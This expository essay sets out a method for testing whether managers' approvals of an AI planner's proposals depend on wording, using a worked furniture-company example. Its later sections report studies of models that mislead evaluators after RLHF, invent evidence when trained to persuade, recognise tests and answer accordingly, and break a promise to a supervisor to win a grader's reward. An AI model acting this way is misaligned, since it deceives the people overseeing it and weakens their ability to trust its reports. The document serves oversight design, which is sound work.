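Suppose a furniture company has 150 managers who approve or reject an AI planner's proposals. The tester picks eight typical plans. One is to buy timber from a new supplier for a year, which would cut the timber bill from exactly $600,000 to exactly $510,000. Each delivery has a 94% chance of arriving on time, and the company can cancel at any time. The tester describes this plan in two ways, both of which give the current bill and the right to cancel. The favourable description adds the $90,000 saving and the 94% chance of an on-time delivery,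 while the unfavourable one adds the $510,000 the company would still pay and the 6% chance of a late delivery.

In the worse copy, the company can't cancel the contract. Every manager knows that the company's purchasing rules forbid such contracts, so managers should reject this copy however the tester words it. Each of the other seven plans also has a copy that breaks a rule.

For each pairing of a manager with a plan, a computer picks the permitted or the forbidden version of the plan and one of the two wordings. This produces 1,200 answers, or 300 for each combination of version and wording.

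| | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording | Wording gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted version approved | 84% | 72% | 12 points |
| Forbidden version approved | 58% | 34% | 24 points |
| Discrimination | 26 points | 38 points | |

The wording gap averages 18 points. Suppose its 95% interval, allowing for repeated votes by the same managers, runs from 12 to 24. Discrimination averages 32 points.

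Three weeks later, the managers read the plans again. They change 14% of their answers when the text is identical, 15% when it has a trivial edit and 27% when it uses the other wording. Recognising the text evidently makes little difference, so most of the extra changes after rewording probably come from the framing.

The company set its thresholds before the test and based the most important one on the purpose of the approvals. An earlier audit suggested that one in ten of the planner's proposals breaks a rule. The company wants a manager's approval to at least halve that proportion, to 5% or less, even if the planner describes forbidden plans favourably and permitted ones unfavourably. Out of 1,000 proposals described that way, the managers would approve 58 of the 100 forbidden ones and 648 of the 900 permitted ones. Forbidden plans would then make up 58 of the 706 approved, or 8.2%.

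| Measure | Threshold | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording gap | Whole 95% interval below 10 points | 12 to 24 points | Fail |
| Average discrimination | At least 40 points | 32 points | Fail |
| Forbidden share of approved plans, with the worst choice of wordings | At most 5% | 8.2% | Fail |
| Answers changed after exact repetition | At most 20% | 14% | Pass |
| Extra changes after trivial edits | At most 5 points | 1 point | Pass |

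The last two rows check whether the test worked. If managers had changed 35% of their answers after rereading identical text, the company would have learnt that their approvals were unreliable but little about the effect of wording.

The company had also agreed on what a failure would mean:

- A manager's approval no longer suffices for any plan that the company can't reverse. A second reviewer must also approve it, working from the record and not from the planner's description.
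- Plans that managers have approved but nobody has started go to the same reviewer.
- The planner's descriptions give way to a standard form that states both sides of every figure, such as the chances of on-time and late delivery.
- The managers' approvals regain their old force only after they pass a new test with different plans.

Without such an agreement, a company that depends on quick approvals would be tempted to decide afterwards that 18 points is not so bad.

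Suppose the tester repeats the exercise with the standard form and twelve new plans, changing only the order and emphasis of the figures between the two wordings. Managers now approve 81% of the permitted versions under one wording and 78% under the other, and 31% and 26% of the forbidden ones. The wording gap is 4 points, with an interval from −1 to 9, and discrimination is 51 points. With the worst choice of wordings, forbidden plans would make up 4.2% of those approved. The process passes, but the result applies only to these managers, this form and plans of this kind.

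### One-off decisions and very complex plans

A chief executive who decides once whether to close a factory gives the tester only one answer. Asking again with a second description wouldn't help much, because the executive might answer differently by chance or repeat the first answer from memory.

Asking people whether the wording affected their approval is no better. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people judge products using Amazon's AI-written summaries and customers' reviews. Participants said they preferred the reviews, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

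Testing similar executives would show only how wording affects them on average. If the observer most needs to trust a yes, the company should also give the executive the unfavourable description, since a yes despite that wording is stronger evidence. However, the executive may then reject some plans that he or she would have approved under a balanced description, so a no becomes weaker evidence.

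Other plans are too complex for anyone to confirm that two descriptions are equivalent. A plan to reorganise a company's computer network might involve thousands of changes, some of which matter only in combination. Short plans can be too complex as well. In Hossain and colleagues' study, when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

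The tester can still check a list of the consequences that matter most, such as whether customers' data leaves the company, and report equivalence for that list alone. Everything else should count as unknown. To find out how well the checkers catch errors, the tester can plant some in the descriptions. If the checkers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the tester shouldn't assume that the descriptions they passed are equivalent. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar study, in which reviewers would see summaries that are deliberately wrong or incomplete.

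If checkers with a week can't work out what a plan would do, an approver with ten minutes probably can't either. The invariance test is then impossible, but the observer already knows that the approval can't be an informed judgement of the whole plan. The company could split the plan into stages that people can understand and ask for approval of each one, but this works only if the stages don't interact much.

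### Omissions and slants that every description shares

Suppose the new timber supplier's only sawmill stands on a river that floods most springs, and nobody put this in the record. Both descriptions leave it out, so they are equally misleading. The managers might approve the plan under both wordings, which would give a wording gap of zero.

The forbidden copies in the worked example wouldn't reveal a problem missing from the record, because the tester wrote the forbidden clause straight into the descriptions. The tester should plant some problems earlier. For example, the tester could put the clause on page 40 of a draft contract and give the contract to whoever compiles the record. If the clause never reaches the descriptions, managers will approve the forbidden version as often as the permitted one, and the low discrimination will reveal the omission. Having two teams compile the record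 separately would catch some further omissions. Neither method would catch a problem that nobody planted and both teams missed.

Using an AI model to write the descriptions adds another risk. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* notes that models can alter, omit or add information, and cites evidence that experts accept models' suggestions with little revision. Checkers should therefore write down what the record implies before they read the AI-written text.

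The rewriter may also share the presenter's slant, especially if both are the same model. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared news summaries by 27 models with summaries by people. The models' summaries often had more framing (selective emphasis and omission), and their framing rates were particularly high for science and public health. Models with similar training might also lean in the same direction, though the study doesn't show this.

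If every description leans towards approval, the wording gap will be too small. The tester can reduce this risk by giving the rewriter only the record, not the presenter's description. The tester also shouldn't tell the rewriter which answer anyone wants. The tester can also have people write some of the descriptions, including an opponent of the plan who has to stay within the record, and then randomly assign both writers and wordings. If the opponent's description gets 15 points less support than the AI's unfavourable one, the AI's version wasn't as unfavourable as it could have been.

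### Approvers who recognise the tests

The furniture company's managers may notice that some requests look odd, or that many more than usual break a rule. They might then read the test plans carefully and approve the rest with little scrutiny. The test would then overstate how well they tell good plans from bad ones, and probably understate the wording gap.

To avoid this, the tester should send test plans through the usual queue, in the usual format and at a low rate. If a manager handles 100 requests a week and 1 in 50 is a test, sending the first eight plans takes four weeks. Forbidden versions should also be rarer than in the worked example, though the tester then needs more answers to measure discrimination.

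Managers should know that tests happen, but not which requests are tests. Afterwards, the tester can ask them to pick out the test plans from a mixed list. If they do no better than chance, recognizing the tests can't explain much of their approval results. If some managers do much better than chance, the tester can compare their approval results with the other managers' and check whether they spent longer on the test plans than on their other work.

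AI approvers raise the same problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, gives examples of models that inferred from the instructions that they were being tested and chose their answers accordingly. A model doesn't get bored working through a queue of requests, so the tester can use real requests and change only the wording.

### Presenters trained on approvals

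If the planner's developer trains it on the managers' answers and rewards each approval, the training favours any description that wins approval, even if nobody intended to make the planner persuasive. Even if the test covers favourable and unfavourable figures, the planner might learn that managers approve longer descriptions, or ones that put the risks in the middle.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar result in small models that are now old. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. People who had a few minutes to check each output accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers and programs after this training, but the share that were correct barely rose. In one version of a reading task, they accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from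 41%. Some of the programs passed the simple checks that people wrote for them but did not work in general.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had two small models play prosecutors in old London criminal trials, working from a fixed list of evidence, and rewarded them for raising another AI model's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Against a sceptical juror, their invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also became worse at recognising their own inventions, so asking such a presenter to check its description would be of little use.

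The jurors were AI models, and nobody has shown that the same training would work as well on a company's managers. But changing the approver may not protect much. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a model that learnt to persuade one AI model also became more persuasive to others.

The best evidence that training can make a model pursue its judge's approval comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developer wanted or what it thought its grader, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. These usually coincide, so the researchers set them against each other:

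1. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish without it.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

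In the full paper's results for the late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so the documents mainly made the other copy more honest.

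These results show that a model can come to do what it predicts its judge will reward, even against its developer's wishes, and that this tendency can grow with training. They make it more plausible that a planner trained on approvals would shape its descriptions to suit the approvers. They don't show that any presenter does so. The grader was automated, the tasks were mostly short pieces of coding, and the model never described a plan to a person. The evidence that the tendency grows comes from a single training run. Seeking approval doesn't by itself enable a model to find wordings that mislead people. A planner that predicted its approvers would reward frankness might even describe its plans more frankly.

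The developer could adapt the method to find out. One copy of the planner would be taught that managers approve reassuring descriptions while the company wants balanced ones, and another copy would be taught the reverse. Both would then describe the same plans. If each copy's descriptions followed what it had been taught about the managers, the planner would be writing for approval. The two preferences need to conflict because, in early trials with only one stated preference, Højmark and colleagues found that models attributed it to other people too. A planner taught only that managers prefer reassuring descriptions might therefore write them because it inferred that the company wanted them as well.

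A simpler option for a company that can't retrain its planner is to add the planner's own description to the test as a third wording. If managers approve 71% of forbidden plans when they read the planner's text, compared with 58% when they read the independent favourable description, something about the planner's text must account for the difference. It could be a false claim, an omission or just an effective style, and comparing the text with the record should help to show which. The company should repeat this test whenever the developer retrains the planner, and keep the results out of the training data so that the planner doesn't learn to pass.

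Developers can also change what they reward. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest examples to imitate, and penalties for dishonest methods. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

The most direct protection is for managers to read only the independent description, so that the planner has no control over the wording. But training on approvals would still affect which plans it proposes. It might learn to propose plans whose faults are hard to record. Those faults would be missing from every description, so the wording gap would not reveal them.
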